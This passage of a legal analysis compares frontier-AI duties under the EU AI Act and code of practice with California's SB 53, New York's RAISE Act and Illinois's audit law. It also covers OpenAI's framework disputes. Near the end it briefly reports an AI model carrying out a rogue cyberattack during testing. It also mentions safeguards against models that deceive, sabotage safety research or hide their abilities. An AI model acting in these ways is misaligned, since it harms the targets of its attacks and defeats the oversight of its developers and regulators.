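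The one-third rule can also leave a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk if a single provider had done all the training. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the first is not responsible for what the second did. Unless the Commission found the modification significant on other grounds, neither company would have systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

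A company can also become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer clearly excludes its model from distribution and use in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second company becomes the model's provider.

### A small model distilled from a large one

Distillation is a hard case for both developer-level and model-level triggers because it can produce a capable model with little training compute. Here, a developer trains a smaller model, the *student*, on text generated by a larger one, the *teacher*.

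Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which makes it a frontier model in the United States and a systemic-risk model in the EU. It generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which a developer uses to train a student with 20 billion parameters. These figures use the earlier estimates of two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it.

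| Use of compute | Operations | Counted for the student in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Writing the text | 2 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the text is publicly accessible |
| Training the student | 2.4 × 10^23 | Yes |

If an outside company does the distilling, its EU total is 2.24 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. The student model is probably general-purpose, so the company has the basic duties, but it has the systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates the model.

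The result changes if the teacher writes 10 trillion tokens. Writing them takes 10^25 operations and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24, so the total is 1.12 × 10^25 and the Act presumes systemic risk. The compute used to write text that the company discards counts too. But if the text is publicly accessible, the compute used to write it does not count, and the total falls to 1.2 × 10^24. A company could therefore avoid the presumption by publishing its training data, without changing the student.

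These totals assume that the student is a new model. If distillation counted as modifying the teacher, the outside company would become a provider only if it used more than 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The guidelines do not settle this directly, but the new-model reading seems better because the student has its own weights and the one-third rule makes most sense for a company that trains an existing model further.

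When the teacher's own provider makes the student, however, the student probably shares the teacher's systemic-risk status under EU rules, whatever its own compute. The European Commission says that techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats a provider's later development as part of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller variants of a larger general-purpose model remain general-purpose, and the same logic should apply to systemic-risk status. The argument is weaker if the provider first gives the student a large pre-training run, since such a run starts a new model.

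The student is almost certainly not a frontier model under SB 53. A court could count the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations only by treating the student as a modified version of the teacher, although the two have different weights. The more natural reading is that the student had its own original run of 2.4 × 10^23 operations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the compute used to generate training data counts, but including it would still leave the student far below 10^26.

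New York uses the same wording, and its legislature's decision to drop distilled models from the RAISE Act supports this reading.

| Who makes the student, and how | EU systemic-risk duties | Frontier model under SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's provider | Probably | No |
| Another company, with 2 trillion private tokens | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| Another company, with 10 trillion private tokens | Yes, by presumption | No |
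| Another company, with 10 trillion publicly accessible tokens | Only if the Commission designates it | No |

Because of the teacher, its developer is still a frontier developer in both states, but neither law requires the developer's framework to cover the student or requires a transparency report when the developer deploys it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the report. For a developer that distils its own models, the EU's model-level law probably covers more products than the American laws do, even though the American laws are triggered at the company level.

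## Duties that continue between releases

A frontier model can stay in use for years, and its developer may go a long time without releasing another. In California and New York, a large frontier developer's duties between releases centre on its frontier AI framework. In the EU, they centre on each systemic-risk model, although companies that sign the code of practice also accept duties covering all their systemic-risk models together.

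### Writing a framework and following it

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's law uses the same words. To implement the framework, the company must give people the authority, time and tools to carry it out. It must also comply with the framework, so a laboratory that sets up a testing team but skips a promised test has broken the law.

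The framework must cover ten topics. Four concern the models: the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of internal use. Four concern the company's general practices: governance, security for unreleased weights, response to critical safety incidents, and use of national and international standards. The other two are partly about release. The company must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It must also explain how it updates the framework and decides when a changed model needs a new transparency report.

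Neither state sets a maximum level of risk. One company could promise not to deploy a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until outside testers have spent a month trying to defeat its safeguards. Another could promise only that senior staff will consider the risk. Both would have addressed the topic, but the first company's duty would be much easier to breach.

The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical, but the wording of the requirements differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The second company's promise would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

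Neither state requires companies to get a regulator's approval for their frameworks. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, announced with $55 million in donations and capital, will help New York's DIGIT review them. DIGIT can also consider rules requiring companies to send it their frameworks, which they now only have to publish. The law gives DIGIT no express power to reject a framework, though the Attorney General could sue over one that omitted a required topic.

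A company can remove material from the published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Reviewing and changing the framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The review can end with no changes, and the developer does not have to publish its findings or announce that the review took place. If the published framework stays the same, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer reviewed it.

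The phrase "once per year" is also slightly ambiguous. If it means once in each calendar year, a company could hold one review in January 2026 and the next in December 2027, almost two years apart. If it means every twelve months, the second review would be due by January 2027. Under either reading, companies that were large frontier developers when SB 53 took effect should finish their first review around the end of 2026.

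If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The laws don't define "material", but presumably raising the threshold for dangerous capabilities counts, and correcting spelling or updating job titles doesn't.

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is a useful test, although SB 53 was not yet in force. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It also added a clause that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

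Under today's laws, the change on persuasion might not count as material. Persuasion could contribute to a catastrophic risk, but the statutory definition of catastrophic risk does not list it. The clause about competitors would almost certainly count as material, because it affects which safeguards OpenAI applies to its most dangerous models.

OpenAI would therefore have had 30 days to publish the new framework and justify the clause. It would have met the deadline, because it published the document with an explanation when it announced the change. Whether the explanation would have been good enough is less clear, because neither law sets a standard for the justification or requires anyone to assess it. A company could probably satisfy the requirement by writing "we changed this rule because our competitors have no such rule."

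The 30-day deadline can also leave a gap between adopting a change and publishing it. Suppose a company relaxes a testing rule on 1 March, deploys a model under the relaxed rule on 10 March, and publishes the new framework on 30 March. It has met the deadline, but for twenty days after deployment the public could read only the old rule. The laws require the company to comply with its framework but don't specify whether that means the adopted version or the published one. If the company implied during those twenty days that it was still following the old rule, it could also breach the ban on misleading statements.

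Under that ban, no frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it has implemented and followed its framework. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post in a year with no release. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

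### The price of breaking a promise

Both states penalise a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework, even if nobody is harmed. The Attorney General must bring a civil action, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to the maximums given earlier. The exception for good-faith statements does not cover breaches of the framework itself, though a court could treat an honest mistake as less severe.

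The laws also leave unclear how to count violations. Suppose a company promises to test its deployed models for cyberattack capabilities every quarter and misses all four tests in 2027. The maximum penalties would be:

| How a court counts the missed tests | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Four separate violations | $4 million | $10 million |

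The New York figure of $10 million is $1 million for the first missed test plus $3 million for each of the other three. If the company also falsely claimed to have run the tests, that would be a further violation in both states.

A $10 million penalty is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion for the same company. The American penalties would do little to deter a very large developer that expected to gain a lot by skipping a test. A lawsuit could still matter because it would show customers, investors and legislators that the company had not kept its word.

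Penalising companies for breaking their own promises may also discourage them from making precise ones. In the example above, a company that had promised to test its models "periodically" would have a better defence. The requirement to cover all ten topics and New York's additional demand for detail limit this problem, but a company can still describe its practices at length without committing to a schedule. National Law Review advises companies to give someone responsibility for each commitment and keep evidence of how assessments affected decisions. That is sensible advice, but each new commitment may bring more work and legal exposure.

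New York's law expressly bars private lawsuits over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause, although only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalties.

### New York's disclosure statement

New York also requires a form of registration called a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer must have a current statement, and have paid its share of the cost of administering the Act, even to keep operating an existing model in the state, so the duty continues after release. A company that released its last model in 2027 and still operates it there in 2031 needs a current statement in 2031.

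Changes in ownership can force a company to renew the statement before its two years are up. The New York State Senate text requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If such a company sells 6% of its shares to a new investor, it would probably have to renew the statement, because its ownership information has materially changed. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more, so ordinary share sales would rarely affect its filing.

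Companies have been able to file since New York opened the portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae. Neither Infobae nor National Law Review names a company that has filed. DIGIT is a new office, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that it had just appointed its first full-time employee.

The penalty for breaking the ban on operating without a statement is small. At $1,000 a day, a full year's delay would cost $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The office can impose the same daily fine for false information that a company leaves uncorrected, and can collect any unpaid share of its costs. The section does not expressly authorise the office to order a company to stop running a model.

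The Attorney General can act when a company fails to transmit a document that the Act requires, so she might be able to add a larger penalty if filing a statement counts as transmitting a document. Infobae reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that do not register.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois will also require disclosure statements and fees, according to LegiScan's summary of the law, *IL SB0315* (2026). More importantly, it adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

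Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that first qualified on 1 January 2029 would come under the duty on 1 April. It would have no such grace period for its framework in California or New York.

Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the statute's call for "an independent audit of compliance", limits the audit to the section on frameworks, as does Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with the Act's requirements generally, as does Skadden, which also includes the company's internal controls. The narrower account seems more reliable because DLA Piper stays closer to the statute's wording.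 If it is right, the auditor would check whether the company had tested its models as promised but not necessarily whether it had reported an incident on time.

In the example of the missed cyberattack tests, an Illinois auditor could ask for the results of each quarter's test and find that there were none. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the passages it removed from published documents. The auditor must then report whether the company has complied. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

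The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, notes an exception for the auditor's fee, which may not depend on the audit's results. The company still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

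Under the other two laws, outsiders have little way of knowing whether a company follows its framework. The audit addresses this problem, but it does less to fix weak frameworks. A company whose framework promised only that senior staff would consider the risk could easily pass by producing minutes of the meeting where they did.

### Continuous duties in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it; track, document and report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

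Under Article 55, none of these duties falls due on the day of release. The article mentions placing a model on the market only as one of three possible sources of risk. This is strong evidence that a model-level trigger does not naturally lead to checks at release. The lifelong duty in the Commission's guidelines supports the same conclusion.

The code of practice sets out a routine for meeting these general duties. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at other points that they choose in advance and justify in their frameworks. A provider that has not signed the code must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

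Those points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, or who can use the model and with what tools. For example, a provider might run automated tests each time training compute doubles, before giving the model control of a web browser, and every three months after release. If the results are worrying, the provider must investigate more thoroughly and may have to repeat the full assessment.

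After release, signatories also monitor how the model behaves in use. They can collect reports from users, reward people for finding flaws, and study incidents involving similar models. They must also give independent evaluators adequate access to the model, free of charge, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. If new evidence undermines a signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the signatory must update its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office before placing the model on the market.

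A signatory's framework under the code takes account of all the systemic-risk models it is developing, selling or using, so it does not need a separate framework for each model. The framework must also set out who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, from senior management down. A single model can bring a provider under the EU's strictest rules, but the provider then has to organise the whole company's approach to risk.

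Signatories must assess this framework at least every 12 months, starting from when they place the model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to believe that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Each assessment must cover both the framework's adequacy and the signatory's adherence to it, and must identify and explain any departures from the framework since the last assessment.

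This is more demanding than the American review, which does not expressly require a company to look for its own breaches. But the American duty can start earlier, because a large frontier developer must review its framework every year even if it has never released a model, while the code's 12-month period starts only with a release.

The EU and the American states also differ on who can read the framework. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California and New York, anyone can read the published framework, but neither state automatically receives the passages the company redacts.

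### Incidents

Some duties can arise when something goes wrong, even without a new release. In California and New York, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. If thieves took the weights of a model that a company had retired three years earlier, and someone died as a result, the company would have to report the incident within the deadlines described earlier. In New York, an urgent warning to the police within 24 hours does not replace the report due to DIGIT within 72 hours, as Infobae notes.

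In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. Signatories of the code must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to disruptions of critical infrastructure.

### When an old model stays in use

Both approaches continue to cover a model long after its release, but they differ in what starts and ends the duties.

| | California and New York framework duties | EU systemic-risk duties |
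|---|---|---|
| What starts them | The company becomes a large frontier developer | A model meets the systemic-risk test or the Commission designates it |
| What they cover | All the company's frontier models | Each systemic-risk model, with one framework for all of them under the code |
| Regular checks | Framework review at least once a year | Evaluations at chosen points, monitoring after release, and a framework assessment at least every 12 months |
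| What ends them | Revenue of $500 million or less in the preceding year | No fixed end while the model keeps its systemic-risk status |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, releases it in 2027, and is still selling it unchanged in 2031. It has released nothing since. In California and New York, the company's framework must still cover the model, and the company must still follow the framework and review it every year. But the model has to be tested again only if the framework provides for tests after deployment. Otherwise, the company can keep selling the model without retesting it.

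In the EU, a signatory has to keep monitoring the model and assess its framework every 12 months, and it can't replace these duties with commitments of its own. It can choose when to run the lighter evaluations, but it has to justify the timing. Continued monitoring matters because an unchanged model can become more dangerous. Users may discover new ways around its safeguards, or another company may build software that lets the model act on its own for longer.

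The difference grows if the company declines. If its revenue falls to $450 million in 2030, it drops to the lighter tier in California and New York on 1 January 2031, but its EU duties don't change. The EU rules offer more protection when a struggling company has an old but capable model, since a company short of money may be tempted to cut its safety staff first.

A healthy company might stop selling a model but keep its weights in storage. In California and New York, the framework must cover security for "unreleased model weights", which probably includes the weights of any model offered only through the company's own servers. The EU code is clearer about when protection can stop. Signatories must generally keep a model's weights secure until they publish or securely delete them.

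## Duties due when a model is released or changed

California and New York classify companies by their own characteristics, but both states also require frontier developers to publish a document each time they release a frontier model. The EU's code of practice calls for a document too, but the company sends it to a regulator and must first decide that the model's risks are acceptable.

### The American transparency report

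The transparency report due by the time of deployment has the same basic contents for every frontier developer, large or small. As the AGORA copy of SB 53 sets out, it must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output it supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on them

Nothing on this list concerns how dangerous the model is. A small company could probably write the whole report in an afternoon.

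A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The law doesn't require outside evaluators, so a developer can meet that requirement by reporting that none took part. Which assessments it must summarise depends on what it promised in its framework. If the framework provides for a single test of biological capabilities, the developer has only that test to summarise.

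New York requires the same information, and both states let companies include it in a larger document. Most leading developers already release each major model with a *system card*, which describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. A system card that contains all the required items counts as a transparency report.

Neither state requires a waiting period between publishing the report and releasing the model, so a company can do both at once without giving outsiders a chance to object first. The company also doesn't have to send the report to a state agency or get anyone's approval.

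The definition of "deploy" determines when the report is due. If a company gives twenty paying customers early access in June and launches the model to everyone in July, it has to publish the report in June, because third parties can already use the model. If those customers have access mainly to evaluate the model, the company can wait until July. Early access often serves both commercial use and evaluation, so the phrase "primary purpose" leaves companies some room to choose the later date.

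### The EU's risk assessment and Model Report

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no deadline tied to a model's release, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) does. A signatory must have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must also complete a full four-step risk assessment before release. The signatory first identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. It then analyses each one by testing the model, working through scenarios, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. Next, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and if they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

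For the third step, the signatory normally defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must be above any the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a company might define a lower tier as helping a novice exploit known software flaws and a higher tier as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The company might place a model in the higher tier once the model succeeds in 20% of the relevant tests.

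The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may understate what the model can do and its safeguards may fail. A model that scored 18% would be under the company's line, but with a sensible margin the company might still treat it as over it.

The signatory can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it, as necessary, until it has added safeguards, reassessed the risks and judged them acceptable.

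The Model Report records all this for the AI Office. It must contain:

- a detailed justification for the judgement that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none were needed
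- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The second half of the first item is unusual because it requires a company to write down in advance what would prove its decision wrong, such as a public demonstration that users can remove a safeguard, and to revisit the decision if that happens.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model is placed on the market, but the code does not make the release wait for the Office's approval. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, it can let the signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, provided the signatory supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Office might therefore not see the test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

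### Disclosing a risk and accepting it

The American reports are duties of disclosure. The EU code adds a duty of judgement.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Must the company judge the risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | The public | No |
| Risk summaries from large frontier developers | The public | Only if the company's framework says so |
| Full risk assessment under the EU code | The AI Office, through the Model Report | Yes, by criteria the company sets and justifies |
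| Model Report | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary | Yes, and it must explain why |

A large frontier developer could write in its transparency report that its model gives expert-level help with biological weapons and that it is releasing the model anyway. The report would comply with SB 53, and the release would breach the law only if the company's framework had ruled it out. Most frameworks will contain some such promise, because the company has to describe how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy, but the law leaves its content to the company.

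The European judgement is also less strict than it sounds, since each signatory chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. The difference is that the signatory must defend those choices to a regulator. The requirement comes from the code rather than from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

### What counts as a new model

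Requiring a report with each new model is simple to administer if AI companies release models one at a time, but they keep adjusting models that are already in use. They fine-tune them, connect them to other models, and add *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools, keep notes or carry out a long task in stages.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider the difficulty of defining a new model a serious defect in laws that focus on models. A strict definition would require companies to make significant disclosures after every small adjustment to the weights or the scaffolding, which would be unworkable. More general criteria could easily miss the changes that matter, because the technology moves quickly and nobody is sure which technical features create serious risks.

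Under their alternative, a company covered by the law would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or deploying, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial added risk of severe harm. This duty would apply whether the company described the decision as releasing a new model, changing an existing one or building a new system around it.

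Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that under such a law "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models". That seems right, but someone, usually a company employee, would still have to decide whether a gain in capability is "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities would remain difficult to detect and measure. The advantage of their version is that the argument would be about risk, and a company that wrongly dismissed a change as minor would still have to account in its next regular report for any major capability it later discovered.

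The defect may not come from model-level triggers. SB 53 covers companies largely based on their own characteristics, but it has the same problem because it requires a report when a company deploys a new model. Any law that imposes a duty at release has to define a release, whatever trigger it uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan's solution changes when the duty falls due, so a legislature could also use it with a model-level trigger.

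### Who decides whether a change is substantial

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a new transparency report when a company deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Neither law defines the phrase, but both require a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it determines when its models are, in the words of the New York State Senate text, "substantially modified enough" to need a new report.

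Companies could set very different rules for when a changed model needs a new report. One might publish a report whenever further training uses more than 10% of the model's original compute, another when its tests show that the model has reached a new risk threshold, and a third whenever it gives the model a new version number. If an update used 2% of the original compute but improved the model's cyberattack abilities enough to reach a new risk threshold, the second company would publish a report and the first would not. The third could avoid publishing one by keeping the old version number.

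Leaving the test to developers has advantages. They know which changes affect their models, and they can revise the test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The public can read the test, and the company must follow it. But a company that writes the test for its own disclosures has an interest in making it hard to meet.

The Attorney General might be able to challenge a very weak test. The laws require the company to describe how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, but they don't make its decision final. A court could find that a model was substantially modified even if the company's own test gave the opposite result. New York's new office could also settle the question by regulation. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, and so no written test, so they can rely only on the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified".

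In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so a requirement to report "before placing on the market" would on its own call for only one Model Report, at the first release. Measure 7.6 of the code also requires signatories to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks.

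The measure gives examples of what can require an update. The model's capabilities may have changed materially because of further post-training, additional tools or more computing power at run time. People may be using the model in a new way, a serious incident may have occurred, or researchers may have developed better tests that cast doubt on the original results. Better tests can require an update even if the model and its uses have not changed.

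If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the change available. It can reuse parts of the old assessment that still hold. If something else requires the update, such as an incident, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them after learning of the problem.

The code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and *affordances* (the tools and access that determine what it can do) have not changed since the last report. No update is needed either if the signatory will have a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the current model qualifies under the code as similarly safe to one already assessed.

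Measure 7.6 is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for regular reports, with extra ones for major changes. They presented this as a benefit of regulating companies, but the version in operation is part of a law with a model-level trigger. Its reports are narrower than those they proposed, because each covers a particular model rather than everything the company is training or storing.

### Three changes that keep the same name

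The differences are clearest when a company changes a model without announcing a new one. Suppose the developer of the earlier model, with 300 billion parameters and 1.06 × 10^26 training operations, is large and has signed the EU code.

In the first case, the developer spends another 2 × 10^24 operations training the model to find flaws in software, then replaces the old version without telling anyone (a silent update). The extra training uses about 2% of the original compute, so a framework that measures changes by compute would probably not require a transparency report, but one that measures them by capability might.

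Under the EU code, an update's effect matters more than its size. If the developer had accepted the model's risks because the model was poor at finding flaws, that justification no longer holds once the update makes it better at finding them. The developer then has to reassess the model before switching to the updated version overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would require disclosure if the improvement was likely to be substantial.

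In the second case, the developer lets the model operate a web browser and run programs on users' computers, but the weights stay the same. The American laws probably do not require a report unless the developer's framework counts such changes. They list "material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as changes that add to a model's training compute, and they treat "other software" as something people combine with a model. They also define an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", which could include the tools, but the reading that excludes them seems stronger.

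The EU code is clearer because Measure 7.6 explicitly mentions additional tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan's list of major decisions includes integrating an existing model into a new system. Their rule would be less useful if a customer did the integration, because the developer would have made no decision to disclose. The EU code also covers that case, because a material change in how others integrate the model is a ground for updating the report once the developer learns of it.

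In the third case, the developer changes only how much computing power the model can use at run time. Many current models reason in text before they answer, and often do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer. Processing a token takes this model about 6 × 10^11 operations, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 6 × 10^15. If the developer raises the limit to a million tokens, a single answer can use 6 × 10^17 operations, a hundred times as much. The model may then solve problems it could not solve before, although the developer has added no training compute, changed no weights and connected no tools.

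A model with a higher limit on run-time compute is hard to call a "modified version" under the American laws. The EU code lists an increase in run-time compute as a possible ground for an update, but only if it materially changes the model's capabilities and undermines the original justification. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would apply to the decision to raise the limit if a substantial gain was likely.

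| Change | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code | Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent update | Depends on the developer's own test | New assessment first, if the old justification no longer holds | Disclosure if a substantial gain is likely |
| New tool connection | Probably no report, unless the framework counts it | Same rule, with tools named as an example | Disclosure on the same condition |
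| Much more run-time compute | Probably no report, unless the framework counts it | Same rule, with run-time compute named as an example | Disclosure on the same condition |

Gradual change is harder for all of these laws to cover. Suppose a developer releases twelve monthly updates, each of which raises the model's success rate on cyberattack tests by three percentage points. After a year the rate has risen from 20% to 56%, although no single update looks substantial. The American laws don't specify whether the developer should compare each version with the previous one or with the one in its last transparency report. If it uses the previous version, it may never have to publish another report.

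The EU's six-month rule deals with this better because it depends on whether anything has changed since the last Model Report. But it covers only a signatory's most capable models. Once the developer releases a better model, it may no longer have to report on the older one every six months, even if millions of people still use it. Regular reports under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover both models.

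### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 led to a dispute in California over a promise in the company's framework. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes the release as the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made the classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

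The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to meet the framework's requirements for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards against a highly capable model that might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

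OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

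Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy because an earlier, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

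That last point is the strongest legally. OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card released with the model. If the explanation only clarified the framework, OpenAI had nothing to change. If it reduced the number of cases that needed safeguards, it was arguably a material change to the framework, and OpenAI would have had to adopt it before relying on it. SB 53 would have allowed that change if OpenAI published a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, similarly told Nolan that the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, but not violate it or lie about it.

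The allegation does not establish a breach. The system card confirms the "High" classification but does not establish that the safeguards were required. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the matter.

The Midas Project complained again in September, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that the company had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for a risk level from one to three for each new model in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological,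 radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project said it could not find these levels for GPT-6 Astra or for the earlier preview and full versions of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI denied any violation. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer May document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The outcome would depend partly on which document is the company's framework under SB 53. If only the Preparedness Framework counts, the missing levels may not matter. If the May document counts, it matters whether OpenAI assigned the levels. If it assigned them but left them out, its transparency reports might lack the required results. If it never assigned them, it would have failed to follow its framework.

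California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) ties the suit to a cyberattack that OpenAI's models carried out during testing in July, not to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and seeks $2,500 per violation. The suit therefore does not address the Midas Project's allegations about releases.

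### The Commission's powers over models and providers

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials express power to take a model off the market. The European Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply.

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do so and demand access to the model, including through a programming interface or its source code.

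Article 93 of the AI Act then lets the Commission ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during those talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

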